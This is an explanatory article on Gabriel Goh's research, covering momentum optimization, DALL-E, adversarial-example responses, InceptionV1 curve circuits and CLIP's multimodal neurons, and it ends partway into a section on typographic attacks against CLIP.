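# Gabriel Goh's research on neural networks, from multimodal neurons to sparse autoencoders

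## Gabriel Goh's career and the basic terms of his work

Gabriel Goh is an applied mathematician and a researcher at OpenAI. Much of his work is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. In 2021 he led a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, which found single units that respond to one concept in photographs, drawings and written words. He later co-authored OpenAI's 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders, small networks that split another network's internal activity into separate parts. He has also worked on image generation for years, co-authoring the papers on DALL-E and DALL-E 3 and leading the research on the image generators that OpenAI built into ChatGPT in 2025. Before joining this research, he worked on optimization, the mathematics of minimizing or maximizing a quantity.

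### From optimization to OpenAI

The bibliography site ML Anthology's *Goh, Gabriel* lists 18 publications. The earliest is "Satisfying Real-World Goals with Dataset Constraints", which Goh wrote with Andrew Cotter, Maya Gupta and the optimization researcher Michael Friedlander for the 2016 NeurIPS conference. Its subject is how to train a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) when accuracy is only one of the things its owner wants. Fairness is the obvious case. Suppose a bank trains a classifier to approve or refuse loans, and wants the approval rate in some group A to stay close to the rate for everyone. One can write that as a constrained problem:

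minimize error(w) subject to p_A(w) ≥ c · p(w)

Here w stands for the classifier's adjustable numbers, p(w) is the share of all applicants it approves, p_A(w) is the share it approves in group A, and c is a number the bank chooses. If c = 0.8 and the classifier approves half of all applicants, it must approve at least 40% of group A. Training then searches the classifiers that meet this condition for the one with the fewest errors. That classifier can't be more accurate on the training data than the best classifier overall, so fairness may reduce accuracy. The condition also complicates training, because the usual methods need quantities that change smoothly, while an approval rate jumps whenever a single applicant switches between rejection and approval.

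Around the same time, Goh ran experiments on his own website. In one, he used optimization to synthesize images that scored high on open_nsfw, Yahoo's network for detecting pornography. In 2017 he published an essay on momentum, a method for speeding up optimization, in *Distill*, an online journal known for interactive explanations of machine learning. Fourteen of the 18 publications on ML Anthology's list appeared in *Distill*, 12 of them in 2020 and 2021, when Goh was working with a group around the interpretability researcher Chris Olah.

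| Date | Work | Goh's credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Paper on dataset constraints | First of four authors |
| 2017 | "Why Momentum Really Works" | Sole author |
| 2019 | Discussion of a paper on adversarial examples | One of twelve authors |
| 2020–2021 | Circuits articles in *Distill* | Co-author |
| 2021 | CLIP | Fifth of twelve authors |
| 2021 | Multimodal neurons in CLIP | First of eight authors, research lead |
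| 2021 | DALL-E | Third of eight authors |
| 2023 | DALL-E 3 | One of four equal lead contributors |
| 2024 | Sparse autoencoder paper (at the ICLR conference in 2025) | Fourth of nine authors |
| March 2025 | Image generation in GPT-4o | Leader for image generation |
| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | Research lead |

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes each author's contribution, which is more informative than the order of their names. Goh "first discovered multimodal neurons", sketched the project's direction and built many of the tools. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, advised him every week, and Olah mentored the team and helped write the text.

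His latest credited role is on GPT Image 1.5, the model behind the version of ChatGPT's image tool that OpenAI released on 16 December 2025. The Portuguese edition of OpenAI's announcement, *O novo ChatGPT Imagens chegou* (2025), lists him as "Research Lead". Goh was still at OpenAI in April 2026, when he appeared in the company's livestream for ChatGPT Images 2.0. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Unveils New Image Generator to Usher in an AI Slop 'Renaissance'*, he told the chief executive, Sam Altman, that photorealism was the style that excited him most.

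### DALL-E and the image generators after it

DALL-E draws a picture from a caption. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues built it using the method of language models, which produce text by predicting one token after another (*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, 2021). A token is an item from a fixed list, usually a word or part of a word. Images have no natural tokens, and treating every pixel as one would make the sequence too long to be practical, so the team trained two networks, one after the other.

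The first network learned to compress an image of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each holding one of 8,192 possible codes, and to rebuild the image from the grid. This reduces 196,608 color values to 1,024 tokens, one per cell, but blurs fine detail such as cat fur or the lettering on a shop front. The second network was a transformer, the design that underlies most language models, with 12 billion adjustable numbers. The team trained it on 250 million images with captions from the internet. Each example was a sequence of the caption's tokens followed by the image's 1,024 tokens, and the transformer learned to predict each token from the ones before it. To make a new image, the transformer starts from a caption and generates image tokens one at a time, each based on the caption and the image tokens so far, until the grid is full. The first network then turns the grid into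 pixels.

Because the picks are partly random, the same caption yields many different pictures, some of them bad. So the team generated 512 candidates per caption, used CLIP to score how well each matched the words, and kept the best. Most of the benefit came from the first 32 candidates.

Human judges compared DALL-E's images with those of DF-GAN, an earlier system. A majority of the five judges chose DALL-E's image as more realistic 90.0% of the time and as closer to the caption 93.3% of the time, although DF-GAN, unlike DALL-E, had trained on that set of captions. CLIP had picked each DALL-E image from 512 candidates, so these percentages measure DALL-E and the CLIP filter together. On a specialized set of bird photographs, DALL-E did much worse than the best earlier system. It was also unreliable at attaching properties to the right object, and when asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas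 sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put both animals in sweaters.

With DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues tried to reduce that last kind of failure, which they suspected came from poor captions in the training data (*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, 2023). People who caption pictures online tend to name the main subject and leave out the background, the colors, and the number and position of objects. Some captions are just advertisements. A model trained on such captions has little chance to learn how words like "three" or "red" should change a picture. The team built a captioner, a language model that receives CLIP's summary of an image along with the text so far, and trained it further on a small set of long, detailed descriptions. They then used it to caption every image in their dataset.

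To measure the effect, they trained otherwise identical image generators on only human captions, on 95% short machine-written captions, or on 95% detailed machine-written captions. They scored the output with CLIP, which rates how closely an image matches a text. When the test captions were human-written, both models trained on machine captions scored slightly higher than the one trained only on human captions. When the test captions were detailed machine-written ones, the lead was large. The first result is stronger evidence, because in the second the test captions came from the same captioner as most of the training captions. They also tested mixtures of human and detailed machine-written captions, and scores rose with the machine-written share up to the maximum of 95%. The remaining 5% keeps the generator from overfitting to the captioner's habits of length and punctuation.

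There is a cost. A generator raised on long descriptions does poorly with the short prompts that people type, so the team had GPT-4, a language model, expand each prompt first. The finished DALL-E 3 did far better than its rivals on DrawBench, a set of deliberately tricky prompts:

| Share of images judged correct | DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 70.4% | 49.0% | 46.9% |
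| Prompts expanded by GPT-4 | 81.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% |

The judge was a version of GPT-4 that can view images, and its verdicts on some tasks, especially counting, were no better than chance. Human raters also preferred DALL-E 3. But Betker and colleagues warn that these results don't measure the effect of the captions alone, since DALL-E 3 was larger than the models in the caption tests and had many other improvements. The main evidence that better captions improve the model is therefore the caption tests, which show a small gain on human captions. DALL-E 3's failures lend some support because they resemble the captioner's. The captioner was bad at stating where objects stood and tended to invent the species of plants, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable at "to the left of" and at drawing particular species.

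In March 2025 GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles text, images and sound, replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's default image generator. The credits of OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) list Goh as the leader for image generation and as one of six people under "Foundational Research". PetaPixel's *ChatGPT's New AI Image Generator Looks Scarily Good* (2025) also calls him the research lead.

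Goh explained parts of GPT-4o's image generation to Robison of The Verge for *OpenAI rolls out image generation powered by GPT-4o to ChatGPT*. He used the word "binding" to mean that each object keeps its own attributes. He said most image models start to mix up colors and shapes at around 5 to 8 objects, while the new one could manage 15 to 20. OpenAI's announcement gave a figure of 10 to 20 and illustrated it with a grid of 16 objects, the best of five attempts. Goh said legible text took "many, many months" of small improvements, and very small text still went wrong.

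Robison describes GPT-4o as generating an image from left to right and top to bottom. DALL-E 3 used diffusion, which starts from noise and cleans up the whole picture over several steps. In this respect, GPT-4o went back to the approach of the first DALL-E. Goh speculated that the change of order might explain the better text and binding. This is untested, and the order cannot be enough by itself, because the first DALL-E also worked token by token and was poor at both. One of OpenAI's sample images shows a whiteboard with a diagram of a transformer feeding a diffusion stage, but the words on the board came from the image's prompt, so they are weak evidence about the design.

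### Neurons, features and superposition

Goh's interpretability work uses the terms "neuron", "activation" and "feature". A neuron is one unit of a neural network. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is a single number, called the neuron's activation. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a layer of neurons outputs. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "curve" or "happiness".

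Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. For example, a neuron might output 9 for a photograph of a cat, 8 for a photograph of a car and roughly 0 for a teapot. Someone who sees only an output of 8 or 9 cannot safely tell whether the picture shows a cat or a car. Later layers of the network may still be able to distinguish them, because they receive the activations of all the neurons together, and another neuron may respond differently to cats and cars.

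Superposition is a hypothesis about why such neurons exist. It holds that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A direction here is a pattern of activations across the layer. Take a layer with only two neurons, let their outputs be negative as well as positive, and give it three features to store:

- cat: (0.5, 0.87)
- car: (0.5, −0.87)
- teapot: (−1, 0)

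Drawn as arrows, these patterns point 120 degrees apart. The first neuron outputs 0.5 for either a cat or a car, so it is polysemantic. A later layer can still test for a cat by multiplying the two activations by 0.5 and 0.87 respectively and adding the results, which gives about 1 for a cat and about −0.5 for either of the others. If a cat and a car appear together, their patterns add up to (1, 0), and the tests for cat and car each give 0.5, a weaker but usable signal. If all three appear, the patterns cancel and the layer outputs (0, 0), the same as for an empty picture. The scheme therefore works only when few of the features occur at once, which is a fair assumption for cats, cars and teapots.

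A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. With just two features, cat at (1, 1) and car at (1, −1), the first neuron again fires for both, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles.

Feature visualization is one way to find what a neuron responds to. A researcher starts with an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. Goh applied the same idea to a network's final score to make his open_nsfw pictures. For the neuron in the example, the process might produce a blend of whiskers and headlights. It might also produce only cat faces, because a cat is enough to raise the activation, and the picture would then not show that the neuron also responds to cars. To find the second meaning, a researcher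 has to run the process several times from different starting points or find the real photographs that activate the neuron most.

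## Goh's essays on momentum and adversarial examples

An optimizer trains a neural network by adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. The basic method is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that lowers the loss. In *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017), Goh explained how momentum, a small change to gradient descent, can make it much faster.

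Goh studied momentum on a problem simple enough to solve exactly, because he thought the usual explanation was correct but incomplete. That explanation compares momentum to a heavy ball that gathers speed as it rolls down a hill and smooths out its path. It doesn't explain why momentum permits larger steps or why it produces oscillations of its own.

### Gradient descent on a quadratic

Let w be the list of weights, f(w) the loss and ∇f(w) the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss for each weight. Gradient descent repeats one update, with a step size α:

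wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − α∇f(wₖ)

Goh applied it to the quadratic f(w) = ½wᵀAw − bᵀw, where A is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. With two weights, this function is a bowl, usually a stretched one. Its gradient is Aw − b, so the minimum lies at w* = A⁻¹b. Subtracting w* from both sides of the update gives a rule for the error:

wₖ₊₁ − w* = (I − αA)(wₖ − w*)

The matrix A mixes the coordinates together, which makes this hard to read. But A has eigenvectors, directions in which multiplying by A only rescales a vector. The scale factor is the eigenvalue λ, and here it equals the curvature of the bowl in that direction. If x is the component of the error along one eigenvector, then

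xₖ₊₁ = (1 − αλ)xₖ

Each component is therefore multiplied by its own fixed factor, 1 − αλ, at every step, independently of the others. A component converges only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so αλ must lie between 0 and 2. The steepest direction limits α, which makes the step much too small for the flattest direction.

The best α makes the steepest and flattest directions converge equally fast, so that 1 − αλ_min = αλ_max − 1. This gives α = 2/(λ_min + λ_max). Put it back into the shrinking factor and the error falls at each step by

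(κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ = λ_max/λ_min

The ratio κ is the condition number. When κ = 1, the bowl is round and gradient descent reaches the bottom in one step. As κ grows, the bowl stretches into a long, narrow valley and the factor approaches 1.

Goh's running example has eigenvalues 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so κ = 100. The best step size is 1.98, and each step then multiplies the three components by 0.980, 0.802 and −0.980. Because the last factor is negative, the steepest component jumps across the valley at every step.

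### What momentum changes

Momentum adds a memory z of past gradients:

zₖ₊₁ = βzₖ + ∇f(wₖ)

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αzₖ₊₁

The number β, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly old gradients fade. With β = 0 this is gradient descent again.

The eigenvectors still separate the problem, but each direction now needs two numbers, the error x and the matching component y of the memory. One step multiplies the pair (y, x) by the matrix

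R = [β, λ; −αβ, 1 − αλ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The long-run speed depends on the eigenvalues of R, which solve

σ² − (1 + β − αλ)σ + β = 0

Their product is the determinant of R, which is β(1 − αλ) + αβλ = β. When the two solutions are complex numbers, they have equal size, so each has size √β, and the error shrinks by √β per step. (A footnote in Goh's essay prints 2√β, having lost a factor of ½. At β = 0.67 that would be 1.64, and the error would grow.)

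This rate doesn't contain λ. Steep and flat directions converge equally fast as long as their solutions are complex, which happens when αλ lies between (1 − √β)² and (1 + √β)². A smaller β gives faster convergence but a narrower range. So the best β is the smallest one whose range still covers every eigenvalue, with λ_min at the bottom edge and λ_max at the top:

√(αλ_min) = 1 − √β and √(αλ_max) = 1 + √β

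Dividing the second equation by the first gives √κ = (1 + √β)/(1 − √β), and hence

√β = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)

This is the formula for gradient descent with √κ in place of κ. In the example it makes a large difference:

| | Gradient descent | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Best step size α | 1.98 | 3.31 |
| β | 0 | 0.67 |
| Shrinking factor per step | 0.980 | 0.818 |
| Steps to cut the error a millionfold | 691 | 69 |

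The step counts use only the long-run rates. At the two edges of the range, the solutions of the equation coincide, which multiplies the error by a factor that grows with the number of steps. If every component starts with an error of 1 and the memory starts empty, the error in the steepest direction first jumps to −2.3, and momentum needs 95 steps, still about a seventh as many as gradient descent.

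Goh also explains momentum with a physical analogy, which works best when α is small. Think of x as the position of a weight on a spring and −y as its velocity. The spring pulls the weight back with a force proportional to λx, and friction leaves it with a fraction β of its velocity at each step. The weight returns slowly if β is too small and swings back and forth for a long time if β is too large. It returns fastest at critical damping, β = (1 − √(αλ))², where the error is multiplied by 1 − √(αλ) at each step, compared with 1 − αλ without momentum. For αλ = 0.01, these factors are 0.9 and 0.99.

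Momentum also widens the range of usable step sizes from αλ < 2 to αλ < 2 + 2β, which is nearly double when β is close to 1. The best step size in the example, 3.31, is just below momentum's limit of 3.34 and would make gradient descent without momentum diverge. Since people rarely know the eigenvalues of a real problem, Goh suggested setting β as close to 1 as possible and then looking for the largest α that still converges.

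### A problem that limits every similar method

Goh used an argument from the optimization theorist Yurii Nesterov to show that no method in a broad class can do better than momentum's improvement from κ to √κ. The class contains every method whose current position is the starting point plus a weighted sum of the gradients so far, even if the weights differ between coordinates. Goh says it includes momentum and Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter.

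The hard problem is a chain of n coordinates:

f(w) = ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½Σ(wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁)² + (2/(κ − 1))‖w‖²

The first term pulls the first coordinate towards 1, the second pulls neighboring coordinates together, and the last weakly pulls every coordinate towards 0. For a very long chain, the condition number approaches κ and the solution is wᵢ* = qⁱ, with q = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1).

Every coordinate starts at 0. Only w₁ has a nonzero slope, so it alone can move in the first step. Each coordinate's slope depends only on its own value and its neighbors' values, so w₂ can't move until the second step, nor w₃ until the third. After k steps, coordinate k + 1 is still 0, although it should be qᵏ⁺¹. The largest error was initially q, so for any method in the class, the largest error after k steps is at least qᵏ times its initial size. With κ = 100, coordinate 11 is still 0 after ten steps and should be 0.11.

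Momentum's best rate is also a factor of q per step, so no method in the class can beat it on this problem in the long run. Goh warned against taking the bound too literally. Reformulating a problem can still lower its condition number, which makes every method in the class faster.

### Losses that are not quadratic

The loss of a neural network isn't quadratic, though a quadratic can approximate it near a minimum. Goh mentioned in a footnote that momentum fails to converge on some specially built convex functions. In *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method*, Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2023) proved a stronger result about the same method for smooth, strongly convex functions, which have a single valley with curvature between two positive limits. For any choice of α and β, either momentum loses its speed-up on quadratics, or there is a function of this kind on which it cycles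 through the same few points forever. Their examples used two variables, and Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues (2026) showed in *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D* that one is enough.

These are worst cases that need not arise when training a neural network. But they mean that the √κ speed-up is proven only for quadratics and may not hold for other functions.

### When momentum helps in noisy training

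Everything so far assumes an exact gradient. Computing one takes a pass through all the training data, so in practice each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data, called a batch. Smaller batches give noisier estimates.

Momentum also carries the noise in each gradient into later steps. With step size α and momentum coefficient β, a single gradient moves the weights by α times its size in the first step, αβ in the next, then αβ², and so on, for a total of α/(1 − β), or 10α when β = 0.9. Goh modeled the noise as random and independent from step to step, and found that increasing momentum makes the errors compound. Momentum still helps early in training, when the gradient is larger than the noise, but it helps less later. He thought it did well on neural networks anyway because the early phase seems to matter more there.

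Theory was slow to explain the benefits of momentum seen in practice. In 2020, Meta AI's *A deeper understanding of the role of momentum in non convex optimization* noted that the best earlier bounds implied slower convergence for SGD with momentum than without it. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives a clearer picture, in which the effect of momentum depends mostly on the batch size.

Momentum seems to be unnecessary at very small batch sizes. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tuned four optimizers on a language model with 30 million active parameters, at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. The optimizers performed almost equally at the smallest batch sizes, but their results differed more as batch size increased. The team then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters using plain SGD without momentum at a batch size of 1, and it performed as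 well as a standard Adam-type setup with a batch size of 512. This comparison slightly favors SGD, because they tried four step sizes for it but used default settings for the Adam-type setup. On a smaller model, where they tuned the step size for both, SGD did slightly worse.

Marek and colleagues, citing Goh's essay, explain that momentum damps oscillations across steep directions, but small batches go with small steps, which don't overshoot, so there is little to damp. The equation for σ leads to the same conclusion. When αλ is below (1 − √β)², its solutions are real, and for β near 1 the error is multiplied by about 1 − αλ/(1 − β) per step, as in plain gradient descent with a step size of α/(1 − β).

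With large batches this substitute stops working, because plain SGD would need a step size beyond its stability limit. In *Compute Efficiency and Serial Runtime Tradeoffs for Stochastic Momentum Methods*, Morwani, Meterez and colleagues (2026) found that for linear regression, constant factors aside, momentum never beats the lowest total computation SGD can achieve. But momentum can keep that efficiency with batches up to √κ times as large (ten times for κ = 100), and so finish in fewer steps. This saves time when many chips work in parallel, but may not help on a single chip.

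Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Momentum in large-batch training* for a fixed number D of training examples, each used once. In one simulated setting, plain SGD stays efficient up to a batch size of roughly D^0.23, and momentum up to roughly D^0.62. For a million examples, ignoring constants, these are batches of about 24 and 4,900. When they trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs, momentum's best result was comparable to SGD's, but momentum performed well over a much wider range of batch sizes. Nesterov's variant of momentum, which measures the gradient slightly ahead of the current position, did better than both at large batches.

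The wider range of step sizes that Goh describes for momentum also depends on batch size. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers and tracked the curvature of the loss, which tends to rise during training and then level off. With large batches it leveled off near 2(1 + β)/α, the limit in Goh's essay, but with small ones it leveled off near 2(1 − β)/α. At β = 0.9 these values are 3.8/α and 0.2/α, compared with 2/α for plain SGD. So with small batches momentum made the limit ten times stricter, as if the step size were α/(1 − β).

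Where momentum does stabilize training, most of its benefit may come from allowing larger steps. In *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), a language model trained by SGD with a step size of 1 diverged without momentum but reached a low loss with β at 0.9 or 0.95. Runs with Adam showed the same pattern.

### Goh's responses on adversarial examples

In 2019 Goh wrote two short responses to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). Adversarial examples are images with changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The changes are too small for people to notice, whereas typographic attacks add visible words. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these small changes often alter "non-robust" features, patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

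To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that a classifier assigned it to another class, then relabeled it as that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, but new classifiers trained on these images still did well on ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Their accuracy was 63.3% when the new labels were random (D_rand) and 43.7% when all images from the same original class got the same new label (D_det).

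Goh suspected that the alterations also carried faint traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), he took ten features from a linear classifier that resists small changes and trained a new linear classifier on only those. It scored 23.5% with D_rand, where guessing gives 10%, so some robust information had leaked. The score is a lower bound on the leakage, since nonlinear features might reveal more. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure apparently belongs to a different dataset, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. With D_det his classifier scored 6.81%, so he found no leakage there and considered the original claim plausible.

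In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh built such features from linear ones. The first example combined many weak, fragile features into a useful one, and the second mixed a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. He considered it a flaw that the paper's definition also covered the mixture.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues called leakage a valid concern and said they had designed D_det partly to rule it out. They accepted that their definition allowed mixtures, but argued that a classifier relying on those would learn the wrong labels from D_det and fail on ordinary images. They also denied claiming that all adversarial examples come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the main finding for both datasets.

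## What neurons in image models respond to

Goh's notes on adversarial examples were about the features a classifier relies on. In the same period, he worked with a group that looked for features inside InceptionV1 by examining one neuron at a time. InceptionV1 is a Google network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The group published its results in *Distill* as a series on circuits.

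In *Zoom In*, the first paper in the series, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that most neurons respond to something a person can name, and that the weights between neurons form small algorithms a person can read. Many researchers doubted this. The group chose neurons that seem to detect curves as a test case because they fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and ear or face detectors, which many did not.

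### Testing the curve detectors

One layer of InceptionV1 has ten neurons that respond to curves, each preferring a different angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested them in *Curve Detectors* using feature visualization, which adds to an image only what raises a neuron's activation. It produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded it for making varied pictures. This shows that curves cause the neurons to fire, but it reveals little about what they respond to in ordinary photographs, where activations are much weaker.

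Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand for one of the neurons, without seeing the activations. The images that activated it most strongly reliably showed curves. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and in many of the weak cases he had seen no curve. When the team weighted each case by the size of its activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to noise and labeling errors, because a picture of what had driven the neuron often revealed a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the neuron's activity to correct the labels that were supposed to test it.

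Artificial curves avoid the problem because the researchers know exactly what they drew. A drawing with the right angle and curvature could raise a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average. Color and brightness mattered little, and sharp corners had less effect than smooth arcs. When the team rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation fell and the activation of the neuron tuned to the next orientation rose. These results leave little doubt that the neurons mainly respond to curves, though they may also respond to something else in rare cases. One weakness is that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

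The ten curve-detecting neurons leave gaps between some angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors that fill some of those gaps, so the search through single neurons had missed part of what the layer represents.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

A neuron's activation depends on a weighted sum of earlier activations, so the weights should show how the network detects a curve. For a curve neuron j, and merging two steps of the real network into one, the formula is

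aⱼ = ReLU(b + Σᵢ Σₚ Wᵢⱼ(p) aᵢ(p))

Here i indexes the neurons of the previous layer, p indexes the positions in a 5 by 5 grid, b is a constant, and ReLU replaces a negative total with 0.

The previous layer has simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues found that when an early detector and a later one prefer the same angle, the positive weights between them lie along an arc in the grid. The later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along that arc. When the two prefer opposite angles, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the later neuron's activation. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared four detectors 90 degrees apart and found the same pattern of weights in each, rotated to match the detector's angle.

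Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Curve Circuits* by using it to build curve detectors, setting the weights of a small network by hand. The network's neurons responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do, across a range of angles and radii. The rules the team had found are therefore enough to detect curves, although InceptionV1 also has many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand.

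Cammarata and Olah did most of the work on curves. Goh helped discover the techniques for studying circuits and wrote the code for an experiment that used the neurons to trace curves in photographs. He had also found the first recurring pattern in circuits, the use of negative weights to make a neuron more specialized.

Distill also published a catalog of the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers. OpenAI Microscope, a website, let anyone look up a neuron's feature visualizations and the photographs that activate it. Unlike the curve detectors, some neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

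### How CLIP matches images with captions

InceptionV1 learned from class labels. CLIP learned from captions on the internet, and many of its neurons turned out to be far more abstract.

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. During training CLIP receives a batch of images with their captions and computes a score s for every possible pairing. The score is high when the two lists, treated as arrows, point in similar directions. For each image i, CLIP converts its scores with all the captions into probabilities:

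P(caption j | image i) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

If an image scores 3 with its own caption and 1 with each of two others, its own caption gets a probability of 79%. Training adjusts both networks to raise that probability, and also to raise the probability of matching each caption to its own image among all the images.

Once trained, CLIP can sort pictures into classes it never trained on. A user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the caption that scores highest for the picture.

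### Multimodal neurons

Goh and colleagues searched the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network for knowledge that captions often depend on: who is in a picture, what mood it conveys or what a sign says. Goh and Michael Petrov found the first example, a Spider-Man neuron that responds to photographs of people in the costume, comic-book drawings, spiders and a picture of the word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly to drawings or text. Cammarata noticed that the Spider-Man neuron resembled neurons in the human brain. In a 2005 study, one human neuron responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

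A few good examples can mislead, so the team studied some neurons over their whole range. For one that seemed to represent Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images with activations from strongly negative to strongly positive. A labeler who couldn't see the activations sorted the images into categories. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations related to Trump. His associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated the neuron more weakly. Four images about Black or gay rights had negative activations. To check this small sample, the team took 20 more from Google, and these also had negative activations.

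The 90% figure shows that a strong activation is a reliable sign of Trump, but it doesn't measure how many pictures of him the neuron misses. Weaker activations are much more common and can have a different meaning, so looking only at the top images can give an incomplete picture of what a neuron responds to. A neuron that the team associated with East Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names, while its medium activations mostly tracked people's ethnicity.

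The team picked these neurons because they were interesting. To see how typical they were, they also classified a sample of 50 neurons from the layer:

| Judgment | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 38 | 76% |
| Polysemantic, with interpretable facets | 9 | 18% |
| Not understood | 3 | 6% |

Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be from 64% to 88%. The estimate also depends on the team's own judgment of whether a neuron's images and words shared a theme. The team found stronger evidence that the neurons carry useful information by building a classifier from them, using an average of three neurons per ImageNet class. Its top five guesses included the right class 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

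### Facets and combinations of emotions

A neuron that responds to faces, drawings and words is hard to capture in a single feature visualization. Goh built on a method of Olah's to develop faceted feature visualization, which lets researchers generate one kind of picture at a time.

Suppose the researcher wants faces. They first train a linear classifier to distinguish faces from other pictures, using the activations of a lower layer. Its weights w show how strongly each lower neuron indicates a face. They then search for the image x that maximizes

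f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where g(x) lists the lower layer's activations, f is the activation of the neuron under study, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gradient ∇f measures how much each lower neuron raises f. A lower neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 3 contributes 6, and w counts this in favor of the image if the neuron indicates a face. Without the gradient, the formula would reward any face at all, including parts that have no effect on the neuron.

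For emotion neurons, the method produces smiling, crying or wide-eyed faces. These pictures show which expression activates a neuron, but they can't show how much its response depends on faces, because the researcher set the method to produce a face.

Goh discovered the emotion neurons, and Cammarata found that they combine. CLIP has dozens of them, far fewer than English has words for emotions. To see how it handles the rest, the team simplified the score for an image and a text to

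score = xᵀWt / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

where x now lists the activations of the image neurons, t is the list of numbers for the text, and W is a matrix. For a fixed text such as "I feel bored", Wt gives every image neuron a weight. The team used several phrasings for each emotion, kept the few neurons that best distinguished it from the others, and removed by hand some that respond to fragments of text. This gave equations such as:

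- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- jealous = success + grumpy
- surprised = celebration + shock
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

Most of the study records what neurons respond to, but a neuron can respond to smiles without affecting anything CLIP does. For the emotion equations, the team also tested whether the leading neurons affect the output. They gave CLIP a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the leading neuron in each equation, and confirmed that the score of the emotion word went up. This shows that the leading neurons influence the output, but not that CLIP recognizes boredom in a real photograph by adding up relaxation and grumpiness.

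### Biased associations

Some of the equations had disturbing terms. The equation for "confident" included a neuron for being overweight, and the one for "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture. The team also found a neuron that responds to pictures of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", as well as "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim".

To check that this wasn't limited to one neuron, they compared the activations of the whole layer. They fed CLIP a picture of each word, recorded the activations and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. Without the subtraction, almost any two words would seem similar, because CLIP's activations are similar for all pictures of black text on white. They then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of activations that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. "Muslims" had a similarity of 0.52 to "terrorist", the highest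 of any word that doesn't contain "terror".

This measures CLIP's response to written words, so it doesn't prove that CLIP would connect a photograph of Muslims with terrorism. Goh and colleagues treated such neurons as warning signs, but noted that a neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't necessarily make a model prejudiced. For example, a neuron that detects hate speech might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

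### Typographic attacks

Alec Radford was the first to notice that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed attacking it with written words. Chelsea Voss measured how well this worked. In the main test, the team wrote a word in the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if a classifier trained on CLIP's activations then chose the target class. Without added text, this classifier was right 74.2% of the time.

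| Added text | Target class | Success rate | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | 7.6% |
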